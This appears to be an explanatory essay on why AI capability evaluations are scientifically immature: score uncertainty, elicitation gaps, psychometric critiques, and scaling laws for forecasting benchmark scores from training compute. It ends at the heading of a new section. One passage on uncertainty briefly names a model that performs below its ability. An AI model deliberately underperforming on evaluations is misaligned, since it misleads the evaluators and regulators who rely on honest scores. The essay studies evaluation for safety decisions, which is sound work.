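# Why the science of AI capability evaluation is underdeveloped: scaling, relationships between capabilities, and post-training enhancements

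## What a capability evaluation measures and what its critics say is missing

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. It may be a few thousand multiple-choice chemistry questions or a single assignment that would keep a skilled programmer busy for days. Researchers have long used such tests to compare methods. Developers, governments and outside auditors now also use them to decide whether a model is safe to release, but some critics say the tests are not yet good enough for that.

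Most of the dispute concerns large language models, which developers build in stages. In *pretraining*, the first and usually the largest stage, the model learns to predict text. In *post-training*, the developer adjusts the model further, for instance with examples of good answers or rewards for correct ones, until it follows instructions instead of just continuing a document. The model's *training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations these stages take, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The finished model does nothing until someone gives it a task, and how they do so affects the result.

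### From a model to a score

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well a model can break into computer systems when it works as an *agent*, that is, through many steps and with little supervision. The evaluator has 200 practice targets, each with a secret string of characters hidden inside. (The example is invented, but its parts are those that Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, set out for evaluations in general.)

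The evaluator first specifies the model's name, its version, and whether it is only pretrained or also fine-tuned. The evaluator then chooses settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Finally, the prompt, the text that opens the session, describes the target, states the rules, and may include a worked example.

A language model produces only text, so a program called the *scaffold*, or harness, has to connect it to the target. The scaffold passes the prompt to the model, reads the command the model writes, runs it on an isolated machine, adds the output to the transcript and returns the transcript to the model for the next step. When the transcript grows longer than the model can read at once, the scaffold shortens it, and a poor scaffold may cut a line the model needed. The model's tools are whatever it can reach through the scaffold, such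 as a command line, a web browser or a program for taking compiled software apart. The evaluator also limits how much text the model can process, measured in tokens, which are chunks often shorter than a word, and might stop each run after two million of them. A run that reaches the limit counts as a failure, even if the next command would have broken into the target.

Grading is easy here because a short script can check whether the model submitted the secret string. For open-ended work, such as a written attack plan, the evaluator needs a judge. If the judge is a model, Carro and colleagues advise against using one from the same family as the model under test, because models tend to favour output like their own. The agent got into 80 of the 200 targets, so the evaluator reports a score of 40%.

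That figure is for one attempt per target. Evaluators may also report *pass@k*, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, which can't be calculated from the single-attempt figure, or vice versa. If the agent has a 40% chance on every target, five independent attempts per target would open about 92% of them (1 − 0.6⁵). If it always succeeds on the same 80 targets and never on the other 120, the score stays at 40% after five attempts.

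*Elicitation* is the evaluator's effort to get a model's best performance by looking for better prompts, scaffolds and tools or by allowing a larger budget. Two evaluators testing the same model on the same 200 targets could easily publish different numbers if one worked on elicitation for a month and the other for an afternoon.

### How much of the score is luck

Some of the uncertainty is easy to calculate. If the tasks are a random sample of the tasks that the evaluator cares about, and success on one is independent of success on the next, then a success rate p on n tasks has the standard error

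SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 40% on 200 tasks has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/200), or about 0.035. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 7 points either way. Halving that margin would take 800 tasks, while a suite of 20 tasks has a margin of about 21 points. If two models are tested on separate sets of 200 tasks, their scores have to differ by nearly 10 points for the difference to be statistically significant at the 95% level.

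Real test sets don't fully meet these assumptions. If fifty of the targets run the same outdated web server, a model that can exploit that server's weakness solves all fifty, so the 200 tasks provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones. A larger limitation is that the formula covers only the chance involved in selecting the tasks. It doesn't account for the choice of prompt, scaffold or budget, for answers that leaked into the training data, or for a model that performs below its ability, so seven points is the smallest uncertainty an evaluator could honestly report here.

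### What the score is evidence of

A *score* is the result of one evaluation under one set of conditions. A *capability* is what a model can do under a stated set of conditions, which may include conditions that nobody has tried. Evaluators observe scores, but the people who act on their results usually care about capabilities.

Much of the gap comes from averaging. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, writes the usual score of a system π on a task M as

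Ψ(π, M) = E[ψ(π, μ)], with μ drawn from p_M.

Here μ is one instance of the task, ψ is the system's expected result on that instance, and p_M is the mix of instances in the test. Suppose the agent opens 70% of the easy targets and 10% of the hard ones. With equal numbers of each, it scores 40%. With three easy targets for every hard one, it scores 55%, though the agent hasn't changed. Burden calls this performance-oriented evaluation and prefers capability-oriented evaluation, which reports a property of the system itself. In his running example of a maze-solver, this means reporting the largest maze the system can reliably solve, which doesn't depend on the mix of mazes in the test, instead of the percentage of mazes solved.

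It is also harder to get, because the evaluator has to know what makes an instance difficult and what the test requires. Burden imagines a program for judging whether a film review is favourable. The program spots the film's title, looks up the average rating online and answers accordingly. It might do quite well on a test of film reviews even though it cannot read sentiment. Such a test lacks what psychologists call *construct validity*, because it does not measure what it is said to measure.

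Nathanael Jo and Ashia Wilson of MIT make the general argument. According to Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a benchmark score is an inference and never a direct measurement, because reading it as evidence of capability already presupposes some theory of what it is to be capable. Most evaluators rely on such a theory without stating it. When they average correct answers they adopt classical test theory, an early twentieth-century model of human examinations:

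φ = θ + ε.

The observed score φ is the true score θ plus an error ε, which averages zero and has nothing to do with ability. For people this is tolerable. A candidate misreads a question or guesses well, and over many questions the accidents roughly cancel. Language models, however, go wrong in systematic ways when the wording, the settings or the surrounding text changes, so Jo and Wilson write the result on question i as

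φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ,

where s is the shift due to the question's wording, r the shift due to settings such as temperature, and g the shift due to context such as the system prompt. The additional terms do not average out. A typical benchmark has one wording per question, and the same few people wrote all of them. If their style costs a model five points, ten times as many questions in that style will leave the estimate five points too low, now with a reassuringly narrow margin.

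Jo and Wilson tested seven openly available models on eight language and reasoning tasks, with each question worded in several ways, and analysed the same answers under four theories to show that the choice of theory affects the results. Average accuracy ranked the models mostly as item response theory did, which estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. But one model had equal accuracy on two tasks and a lower estimated ability on one of them because the questions there were easier. The other two theories break ability into separate skills, and they produced different scores for social reasoning. One could explain poor results on film recommendations only through lower social reasoning scores. The other included world knowledge as an additional skill, which accounted for much of the poor performance, so its social reasoning scores were markedly higher.

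This is a small-scale demonstration. The models were not agents, and the map from skills to tasks was drawn by hand. The paper also assumes that the effects of wording cancel out across all the natural ways of phrasing a question, and it acknowledges that nobody can observe that distribution. It does not claim to establish which theory is right. It asks evaluators to state on a short "Evaluation Card" what a higher score is supposed to mean, what structure the tasks have, which sources of variation they held fixed or averaged over, and whether the conclusion holds under a different theory.

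Jo and Wilson answer two objections. The first is that benchmarks are rough engineering tools, and useful because they are simple. That seems right as long as the scores are used only for engineering, and Jo and Wilson mostly worry about what happens when other people reuse them. The second objection is harder to dismiss. It holds that a score should be judged by whether it predicts accidents and failures in real use, and that a score that did so would need no theory behind it. Jo and Wilson reply that prediction and interpretation complement each other. Burden's reply is stronger because he agrees that prediction is the whole purpose of evaluation. He argues that an average predicts badly when new cases differ from the old ones, and that an evaluator who knows what drives success can predict better.

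### Decisions that depend on the result

These criticisms matter in practice because companies and regulators rely on the scores. Some developers have made if-then commitments, under which they will, for example, tighten security or pause the training of more powerful models if a model reaches a certain capability. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, points to the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies signed safety commitments for their most advanced models. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still agree on what to do if a model reaches a given capability, but if-then commitments depend on measuring that capability accurately. The European Union's AI Act also relies on benchmarks in several provisions, as Carro and colleagues note.

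If the invented hacking test has a threshold of 50%, a score of 40%, give or take 7, is safely below it. But if a better scaffold would have added 12 points, the model is actually above the threshold and the evaluator has cleared it by mistake. Those 12 points are the *elicitation gap*, and a safety margin is the obvious precaution. Wrongly withholding a model, on the other hand, costs money. A decision to withhold could be so expensive that the company challenges it in court, and in January 2024 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, doubted that the evaluations of the time would withstand such a challenge.

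### Three statements of the problem

Apollo Research's *We Need A 'Science of Evals'* (2024) describes a contest over MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. Google had just reported a record score for its Gemini Ultra model, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4, using a new way of sampling and choosing answers. When each model instead took a majority vote over 32 samples, GPT-4 scored higher. Days later, Microsoft narrowly beat the Gemini record with another prompting technique. Both models are long out of date, but the problem remains. If a new technique can always raise the score, a low score is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

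Apollo Research compared AI evaluation with aviation, where the pioneers were content to get off the ground, informal norms followed between about 1920 and 1950, and regulators could base safety standards on statistics only from about 1960. It said that evaluators in a mature field should be able to tell whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, how much of the range of possible inputs it covers, whether repeated runs agree, and how well results on current systems predict results on future ones. It also suggested measuring elicitation by the amount of computation needed before a given behaviour first appears.

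*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) sets a related standard. It expects a science to have theories that yield testable hypotheses, instruments that give consistent and generalisable readings, and a habit of refining both. It gives the example of early thermometers, which disagreed with each other. Physicists learned something about temperature by working to make them agree. AI researchers tend to replace a benchmark within months, which leaves little time to learn from refining it. Thorough evaluation is also expensive. One run of HELM, a broad benchmark from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in access fees and 20,000 hours of processor time.

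*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists 18 challenges and over 200 research questions. One challenge is that capabilities are hard to estimate, partly because researchers have no agreed definition of "capability". In practice, they credit a model with an ability when it does well on a sample of tasks, and different samples have led to different conclusions about, for example, whether language models can reason about other people's beliefs. Anwar and colleagues offer three possible definitions. A capability could be a function that the model reliably computes over a stated range of inputs, such as addition over the integers. It could be a mechanism inside the network that is present whether or not the model is using it, a definition that would suit anyone worried that fine-tuning might later switch on a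 dangerous skill. Or it could be a *latent factor*, an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from how scores on many tests vary together.

Anwar and colleagues also explain why a failed task is ambiguous. The model may lack the ability, it may have misunderstood what the user wanted, or safety training may have suppressed an ability that is still there. The score is the same in all three cases. Successes are ambiguous too. If a prompt explains in full how to multiply by repeated addition, a model that could only add will then multiply. Anwar and colleagues have no method for telling whether such a prompt revealed an ability or supplied one, and it is even harder to tell how much the model itself contributed when it is part of an agent with tools and memory.

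Anwar and colleagues list scale as a separate challenge. The average error in predicting text falls smoothly and predictably as developers add data, parameters and compute, but particular abilities are often very hard to forecast. They see this as a risk because developers can expect a better model without knowing which abilities will improve.

The third statement, Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, announced grants of $200,000 to $5 million, with applications open until 1 April 2025. (Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving that November, as Coefficient Giving (2025) announced.) The request complained that existing tests of dangerous abilities were inadequate, that outside evaluators had too little access to models, and that the science of capability evaluation was underdeveloped. It identified three gaps in that science: how capabilities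 scale, how they relate to one another, and how *post-training enhancements* affect performance. These enhancements include any technique that improves a model's performance after pretraining, whether it alters the model, as fine-tuning does, or only the way people use it, as prompts, tools and scaffolds do.

Coefficient Giving asks how different capabilities scale with model size, computing resources and post-training enhancements, and whether anyone can predict how smoothly performance on a particular task will improve.

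Coefficient Giving asks about relationships between capabilities because many important abilities are expensive to test, and a cheap test that predicted them would help evaluators decide when the expensive one is worth running. It asks how robust the link is between simple measures and complex abilities, whether that link changes with the model's size and design or with the ability being tested, and whether researchers can split a dangerous capability into components and track each one separately.

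The request on enhancements begins with a more basic question, which is how to quantify the effort put into elicitation, scaffolding and tools. It also covers how quickly the returns to more effort diminish, whether those returns differ between large and small models, and which advances should require an evaluator to retest a model after its release. Retesting matters because these advances can make a score out of date even when the model itself hasn't changed.

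A commenter on the funding announcement objected that companies' safety frameworks were "safety-washing" and that no decision could be based on tests like the ones in use. Open Philanthropy replied that the existing tests were useful, but conceded that they were imperfect proxies and would have to become harder and more robust before anyone could rely on them.

### The reply from psychometrics

Another group of critics agrees that evaluation practice is poor but doubts that the science is missing. Within weeks of Apollo's post, the *2024 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* applauded the initiative and added remarks on history and "reinventing the wheel". Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* to a textbook on AI measurement treats evaluation as a problem of measuring things that nobody can observe directly, which psychometrics and educational testing have worked on for a century.

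Burden argues at length that AI evaluators have ignored most of the relevant literature in psychology and animal behaviour. Psychologists already know how to infer hidden abilities from patterns of test results and how to check whether a test measures what it should. Animal behaviour researchers know how to rule out simpler explanations before concluding that a crow or a chick has a sophisticated ability. Burden is particularly critical of "evals" in the style of the new safety organisations, which look for dangerous behaviour and prove little when they find none. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) describes a field that has split into schools with conflicting vocabularies, which tend to overlook each other's work.

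The criticism that AI evaluation neglects psychometrics is fair for much of benchmark practice, but less so for the researchers who set the field's agenda. Anwar and colleagues propose factor analysis, a standard psychometric technique, as one way to define capability. One of those colleagues, José Hernández-Orallo, also worked on the 2025 survey with Burden. Jo and Wilson took their theories directly from psychometrics.

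Burden acknowledges limits to how well methods from human psychology transfer to AI. Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete grids of patterns, is a good measure of fluid intelligence in humans. In the 1990s, computer programs were beating most people at it but could do little else. The test works on humans because they share a cognitive architecture, so people who are good at the puzzles tend to be good at other tasks. Many statistical methods in psychology also need a large population of broadly similar subjects, whereas advanced AI models are few, differ in design and are soon replaced.

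Some of the missing knowledge also falls outside psychology. AI evaluators need to know how a model's scores would change if it were trained with ten times as much computation or given a better scaffold, and examiners of schoolchildren face no such question. Psychometric methods can help AI researchers define the ability being measured, but researchers have to run experiments on models to learn how that ability changes with computation and scaffolding.

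## Predicting benchmark scores from training compute

Before a long training run, developers want to know what the finished model will be able to do. They can forecast the *pretraining loss*, which is the model's average error on text held out of its training. But they have much more trouble forecasting scores on *downstream tasks*, such as answering questions or writing code, even when the test is an ordinary multiple-choice exam.

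### The loss law

At each position in a held-out text, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The pretraining loss is the average over a very large number of tokens. A slightly better model assigns slightly higher probabilities to many of them, so the average falls smoothly as models improve.

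The formula that most researchers use for it became popular through a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues:

L(N, D) = E + B/N^β + G/D^γ.

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data. Researchers find B, G, β and γ by fitting the formula to models they have already trained. If β is 0.3, a model with ten times as many parameters has half as much extra loss from its finite size.

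Training takes roughly 6ND floating-point operations, so with a fixed amount of compute C a larger model has to make do with less text. If the developer splits the compute in the best way, the formula reduces to a power law:

L − E ∝ C^(−βγ/(β+γ)).

With both exponents at 0.3, ten times the compute removes about 29% of the avoidable loss. The next tenfold increase removes 29% of what is left.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that, as training compute increases, a model's parameters should grow much faster than its training data, so developers trained several early models on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that the two should grow at the same rate. Other researchers traced the contradiction to choices such as which parameters to count and how to tune models of different sizes (Lourie, Cho et al., 2026, *Small-Scale Experiments*). These choices matter most in small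 models, the ones researchers can afford to train in large numbers.

### Where the smoothness goes

On a multiple-choice benchmark, the evaluator often doesn't ask the model to write anything. A program reads off the probability that the model gives to each of the offered answers and takes the most probable one as the model's choice. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed this calculation step by step:

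log p(correct) → p(correct) → p(correct) / Σ p(offered answers) → 1 or 0.

The scoring program starts with the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, which is the loss on a single question. It converts this to a probability, divides it by the total probability of all the offered answers, and awards a point if the correct answer has the largest share.

Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.02 and one wrong answer 0.01, with almost no probability on the other options. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The loss on the correct answer has fallen from 3.9 to 3.2, as a scaling law would predict. But the correct answer's share of the probability across the options has dropped from 67% to 44%, and the larger model gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, the developer would also have to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers, which can't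 be determined from the pretraining loss.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the result correlated with training compute across the models of a family. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, about 90% had a correlation above 0.75 when the result was the log-probability of the correct answer. Only about 40% did when the result was the probability of the correct answer divided by the total probability of all the offered answers. Marking answers as right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The Brier score, a commonly suggested smoother measure that gives partial credit for probability placed on the correct answer, didn't restore the correlation. This makes sense because the Brier score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

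These results are for individual questions, though. A benchmark score averages over hundreds or thousands of questions, so some of the reversals cancel out. How much they cancel varies by benchmark, and the loss law doesn't predict it.

### Two curves and their combined error

The usual way around this is a two-stage forecast. The researcher trains a series of small models, fits one curve from compute to loss, and fits another from loss to accuracy. The accuracy curve is often a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of guessing and flattens out near a maximum:

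accuracy = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))).

Here b is the guessing level, a is the distance from there to the maximum, L₀ is the loss at the midpoint, and k sets the steepness. Meta used a version of this method for its Llama 3 models. Loss is a convenient go-between because models of different sizes that reach the same loss tend to get similar scores, so they can share one accuracy curve. (Some researchers instead use a latent factor inferred from other benchmarks.)

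The drawback is that the accuracy curve receives a forecast loss, with whatever error that forecast has. For small errors,

error in accuracy ≈ (slope of the accuracy curve × error in loss) + error of the accuracy curve itself.

Suppose accuracy rises by 15 points for every 0.1 that the loss falls. An error of 0.03 in the loss forecast then causes an error of 4.5 points in the accuracy forecast. The accuracy curve will add its own error, because the researcher fitted it to small models' losses and is now applying it to a lower one.

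In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple compared this two-stage method with curves that predict accuracy directly from compute. They fitted both to smaller models and tested the forecasts on larger ones. Their direct law was off by an average of 1.5 percentage points, while the two-stage forecasts were off by 4.4 points with a straight line for the accuracy curve and 4.7 with a sigmoid. A better fit to the smaller models also did not guarantee a better forecast. On ARC-Challenge, the two-stage sigmoid fitted those models better than one of the direct curves did, but extrapolated worse.

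Better loss forecasts would not remove all of the error. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) predicted benchmark scores with sigmoid curves, using each model's true loss instead of a forecast. The predictions were still off by an average of 3.56 points across 66 tasks.

### Early forecasts

The best-known forecast of a capability appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. It also predicted scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most one thousandth. The method was a power law for the average logarithm of the pass rate:

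−mean[log(pass rate)] = a/C^k.

OpenAI recorded the forecast before GPT-4 had finished training, which makes it stronger evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But the forecast left out the 15 hardest HumanEval problems. OpenAI sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on how smaller models performed. The published graph shows only the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. According to OpenAI, the forecasts for four of the other groups were almost as accurate, and GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

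There is a mathematical reason to exclude the hardest problems, though it may not have been OpenAI's. If the small models never solve a problem, their measured pass rate is zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the method only works on problems that small models solve at least occasionally.

Three months later, Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested the idea on other developers' models. Epoch collected results for 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. It estimated each model's loss from its size and training data, fitted a sigmoid from loss to benchmark score without the largest models, and then used the curve to predict those models' scores. For MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, which average over many subjects or tasks, forecasts across a tenfold increase in compute were off by 6 percentage points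 on average.

That error is about the same as the margin of error of a 200-question test, so it is a respectable result. Predictions for single tasks were less accurate. Epoch predicted over half of them with an error below 10%, but a minority, including many multiple-choice tasks, had far larger errors. Steep rises in scores were hard to predict from models that scored poorly. Epoch also projected the training compute at which BIG-Bench scores would pass 80%, its figure for human performance. Its central estimate was about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and it was 90% confident that 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about eight times as much, would be enough.

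### Eighteen tasks out of 46

Averages over many tasks are the easy case. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 individual tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues and looked at how accuracy changed as the loss fell. They counted a task as predictable if its accuracy y closely followed

y = a·exp(cL) + b,

a curve that becomes a straight line once the researcher transforms the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, did. They sorted the other 28 into five patterns.

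| Pattern | Accuracy as the loss falls | Likely result of extrapolating from small models |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Falls | A further fall, which is wrong if the trend later turns |
| Nonmonotonic | Changes direction | Wrong direction after the turn |
| Noisy | Improves with a lot of scatter | Right direction, large error |
| Trendless | Shows no clear change | No usable forecast |
| Breakthrough | Stays low, then climbs steeply | Little or no progress |

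People usually use "emergence" to mean the breakthrough pattern. In inverse scaling, larger models do worse. One example is Hindsight Neglect, a task in which models judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds. Good bets sometimes lose, and larger models increasingly judged bets by their outcomes. The GPT-4 report shows that GPT-4 reversed this trend and did well on the task, so extrapolating from earlier models would have predicted a decline in performance when it actually improved.

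Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that a trend can depend on seemingly harmless details, such as the text used to measure loss. Researchers need a common text to compare models trained on different data, and there is no agreed choice. Changing this text changes the measured losses, which are plotted on the horizontal axis, but not the models or their benchmark scores. One comparison involved models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, two large collections of text. On HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage, both groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When it was measured on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the same switch reversed which training collection looked superior.

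How a test is set up also matters. Ten tasks appeared in both Gadre et al. and Magnusson et al. The studies used different prompts, model designs and evaluation software, and for some tasks one study used lettered options while the other used sentence completion. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell irregularly in Gadre et al., which used fewer answer options, but scaled cleanly in Magnusson et al. MMLU scores improved in both, but the trends differed in shape and noisiness.

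BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre's data but no visible one in Magnusson's, whose models covered too narrow a range of losses for an upward trend to stand out from the noise. At least some of the "trendless" results in this literature are therefore probably due to the models tested rather than the task. Lourie, Hu and Cho also had to leave out one benchmark because a version of the evaluation software marked the wrong answers as correct.

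The 39% figure is therefore specific to one set of models, one set of tasks and one family of curves. Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that better methods might raise it. But they used standard tasks and training data, and needed no special effort to find tasks where prediction failed.

### Apple's law

Krajewski and colleagues reached a much more optimistic conclusion later that year. They trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, and tested them on twelve popular benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. For models with a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, they propose

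−log Q = A/C^α.

Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are positive constants that differ between benchmarks. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies −log Q by the same factor, 10^(−α). Plotted against the logarithm of compute, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100%. The law closely resembles the one OpenAI used for GPT-4, except that OpenAI averaged the logarithms over problems, while Apple takes the logarithm of the average.

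On multiple-choice tests, a model that knows nothing still gets some answers right, so Krajewski and colleagues first rescale the accuracy:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random).

If guessing gives 25%, a raw score of 50% becomes 0.33 on a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1. The guessing level was estimated from ten tiny models instead of being assumed to equal one divided by the number of options.

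For the main test, they fitted the law to models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The mean absolute error over the twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points. The error was about half a point on SciQ (science questions), 3.0 points on HellaSwag, and 5.6 points on GSM8K (multi-step school mathematics problems).

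Krajewski and colleagues also tried a more flexible curve with a break in it, where the trend can change. Its average error was 2.5 points, higher than the simple law's because of a few large misses. Each curve was closer on six of the twelve benchmarks. These data are weak evidence that −log Q = A/C^α is the true form of the relationship, and the researchers don't claim to know why it works.

### Whether the two findings conflict

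Krajewski and colleagues cite Lourie, Hu and Cho as an example of the view they challenge. Both groups could be right, because they asked different questions about different models.

The two studies had different standards of success. Lourie, Hu and Cho asked whether a task followed one particular shape, and they counted tasks that follow a sigmoid as failures. Apple's curve is itself S-shaped, so it might fit some of those "breakthrough" tasks quite well once accuracy has begun to rise. But with positive A and α, the curve can only rise with compute, so it can't fit a benchmark with inverse scaling. Larger models reliably do better on the twelve benchmarks.

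Apple also removed much of the variation that caused the trouble. All the models in the main experiment trained on the same mixture of web text, code and mathematics, and the direct law doesn't require measuring loss on a common text. When Krajewski and colleagues trained another series on C4 alone, the law again fitted well, but only on eight of the benchmarks. These models did no better than chance on the code and mathematics tests because C4 contains too little of either, so nobody could have predicted those scores from the amount of compute.

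The fixed token ratio is a smaller concern than it seems. The main results use 20 tokens per parameter, and many developers train on far more text than that. But Krajewski and colleagues extended the law with separate terms for parameters and data, much like the loss law. Its average error was 1.8 points on a test group that included every model trained at 160 tokens per parameter.

A more serious problem is that the extrapolation is short. Its factor of 6.7 is less than the tenfold step in Epoch's back-tests and far less than the factor of 1,000 in OpenAI's forecast. Apple's largest models used about 4 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of the compute at which Epoch expected BIG-Bench scores to pass 80%. The law may well hold at that scale, but these experiments can't establish that it does.

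Krajewski and colleagues fitted the law only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. This is statistically sensible, and they acknowledge that forecasts become reliable only above a compute threshold that varies by task. But it means the law applies only after a capability has appeared, and the fit leaves out the part of the curve needed to predict when models will first be able to do something dangerous.

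A developer that keeps its data and training methods fixed can probably forecast the score of its next, somewhat larger model to within a few points on a familiar benchmark where its small models have already made progress. An outside evaluator would find this much harder because developers often don't publish their data or compute. Both would be forecasting the pretrained model's score, and Krajewski and colleagues warn that later fine-tuning can change the relationship between compute and scores.

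### Three curves through two points

A small calculation illustrates the problem with long extrapolations. Suppose a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP has an accuracy of 0.30 on a benchmark where guessing scores zero, and a model trained with 10²² FLOP has an accuracy of 0.50. What will models trained with 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP score?

Under Apple's law, −log Q is 1.204 for the smaller model and 0.693 for the larger, so ten times the compute multiplies −log Q by 0.576, which corresponds to α = 0.24. Another tenfold increase in compute lowers −log Q to 0.399, or an accuracy of 0.67, and one more lowers it to 0.230, or an accuracy of 0.79.

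A sigmoid with a ceiling of 1 fits the same two points. On this curve, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 7/3. A sigmoid with a ceiling of 0.8 also fits the points, and that ceiling would be reasonable if a fifth of the questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

| Training compute | Apple's law | Sigmoid, ceiling 1 | Sigmoid, ceiling 0.8 |
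|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 10²² FLOP | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

The three forecasts differ by at most 4 points one step ahead, which is too small a difference to measure reliably with a 200-question test. The gap grows to 10 points two steps ahead. If a safety commitment took effect at a score of 80%, the developer's choice of curve would determine whether it expected to reach that score.

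Errors in the measured scores distort the forecast as much as the choice of curve does. If the true accuracy at 10²² FLOP was 0.47 or 0.53 instead of 0.50, a difference well within the margin of error of a 200-question test, the forecast for 10²⁴ FLOP under Apple's law would range from 0.74 to 0.84.

Real studies use dozens of models instead of two, which reduces the sampling error and rules out some of the curves. The extra models help much less with estimating the ceiling, because scores between 0.3 and 0.5 carry little information about where the curve will level off. Krajewski and colleagues provide a version of their law with a ceiling below 1 for benchmarks with faulty questions, but researchers still have to work out the ceiling.

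### Forecasting from very small models

In 2026, Nicholas Lourie, who co-led the study of the 46 tasks, worked with a different group to investigate why experiments on small models so often mislead. They studied the loss, supposedly the easy part to predict. They fitted the loss law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million.

The answer was mostly tuning, which means trying different combinations of the settings chosen before training. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step. When the researchers tried 4 combinations for each model size, they found no scaling law. With 16 they still couldn't estimate one reliably, with 64 it was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are more sensitive to these settings. Among models with 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen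 combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few settings on small models is measuring the quality of the settings as much as the effect of size. Thorough tuning is practical at this scale, since a single run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

Long forecasts were unreliable even with good tuning. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several separate samples of runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it, because each sample gave a different estimate of E, the loss that remains for a perfect model. The ceiling problem recurs here because the forecast depends on where the curve flattens, but all the data come from the part that is still falling.

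The choice between a shared E and a separate E for each design mattered when Lourie and colleagues compared two ways of arranging a network's normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside it in a workable range. With separate values of E, the fitted curves showed the design that was behind in the experiments overtaking the other at larger scales, but with a shared E it never did. Lourie and colleagues recommend trusting the comparison near the data.

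Models with the same loss have similar capabilities if they learned from the same data, but this doesn't hold when the data differ. Small experiments can therefore help a developer choose between designs, but they are much less useful for choosing training data or predicting a particular score.

Hu and colleagues used a small neural network instead of a formula. They trained it on 144 public training runs to predict how benchmark scores develop. The network takes the scores from the first 20% of a new run, along with the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to 256,000 individual words of text, and forecasts the scores for the remaining 80%. Its average error over the 66 tasks was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 points for the sigmoid curves, which used the true loss.

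The comparison somewhat overstates the network's advantage, because only the network received early scores from the run being predicted. Those scores alone were enough for a version of the network to beat the sigmoids on nine of the ten main benchmarks. Adding the average loss made that version worse on eight of the ten, while adding the separate word probabilities improved it on all ten. Averaging makes the loss easy to forecast, but it seems to discard much of the information needed to predict benchmark scores.

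Hu and colleagues also tested all the methods on model families not used in the fitting, including one with a different kind of architecture. The formula-based laws had around four times as much error on these families as on new runs of familiar models. This is a problem for an outside evaluator who wants to fit a curve to public models and apply it to a private one. The learned network held up better, but it needs data from the first fifth of the training run, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to start a run.

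The network's error estimate is a range that should contain the true score 80% of the time, and in tests it did so 77.6% of the time. A developer with a safety threshold of 50% and a forecast of 45% needs such a range to know how likely the model is to exceed the threshold. Krajewski and colleagues list the lack of an error estimate among the limitations of their law.

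## Sudden jumps in measured ability

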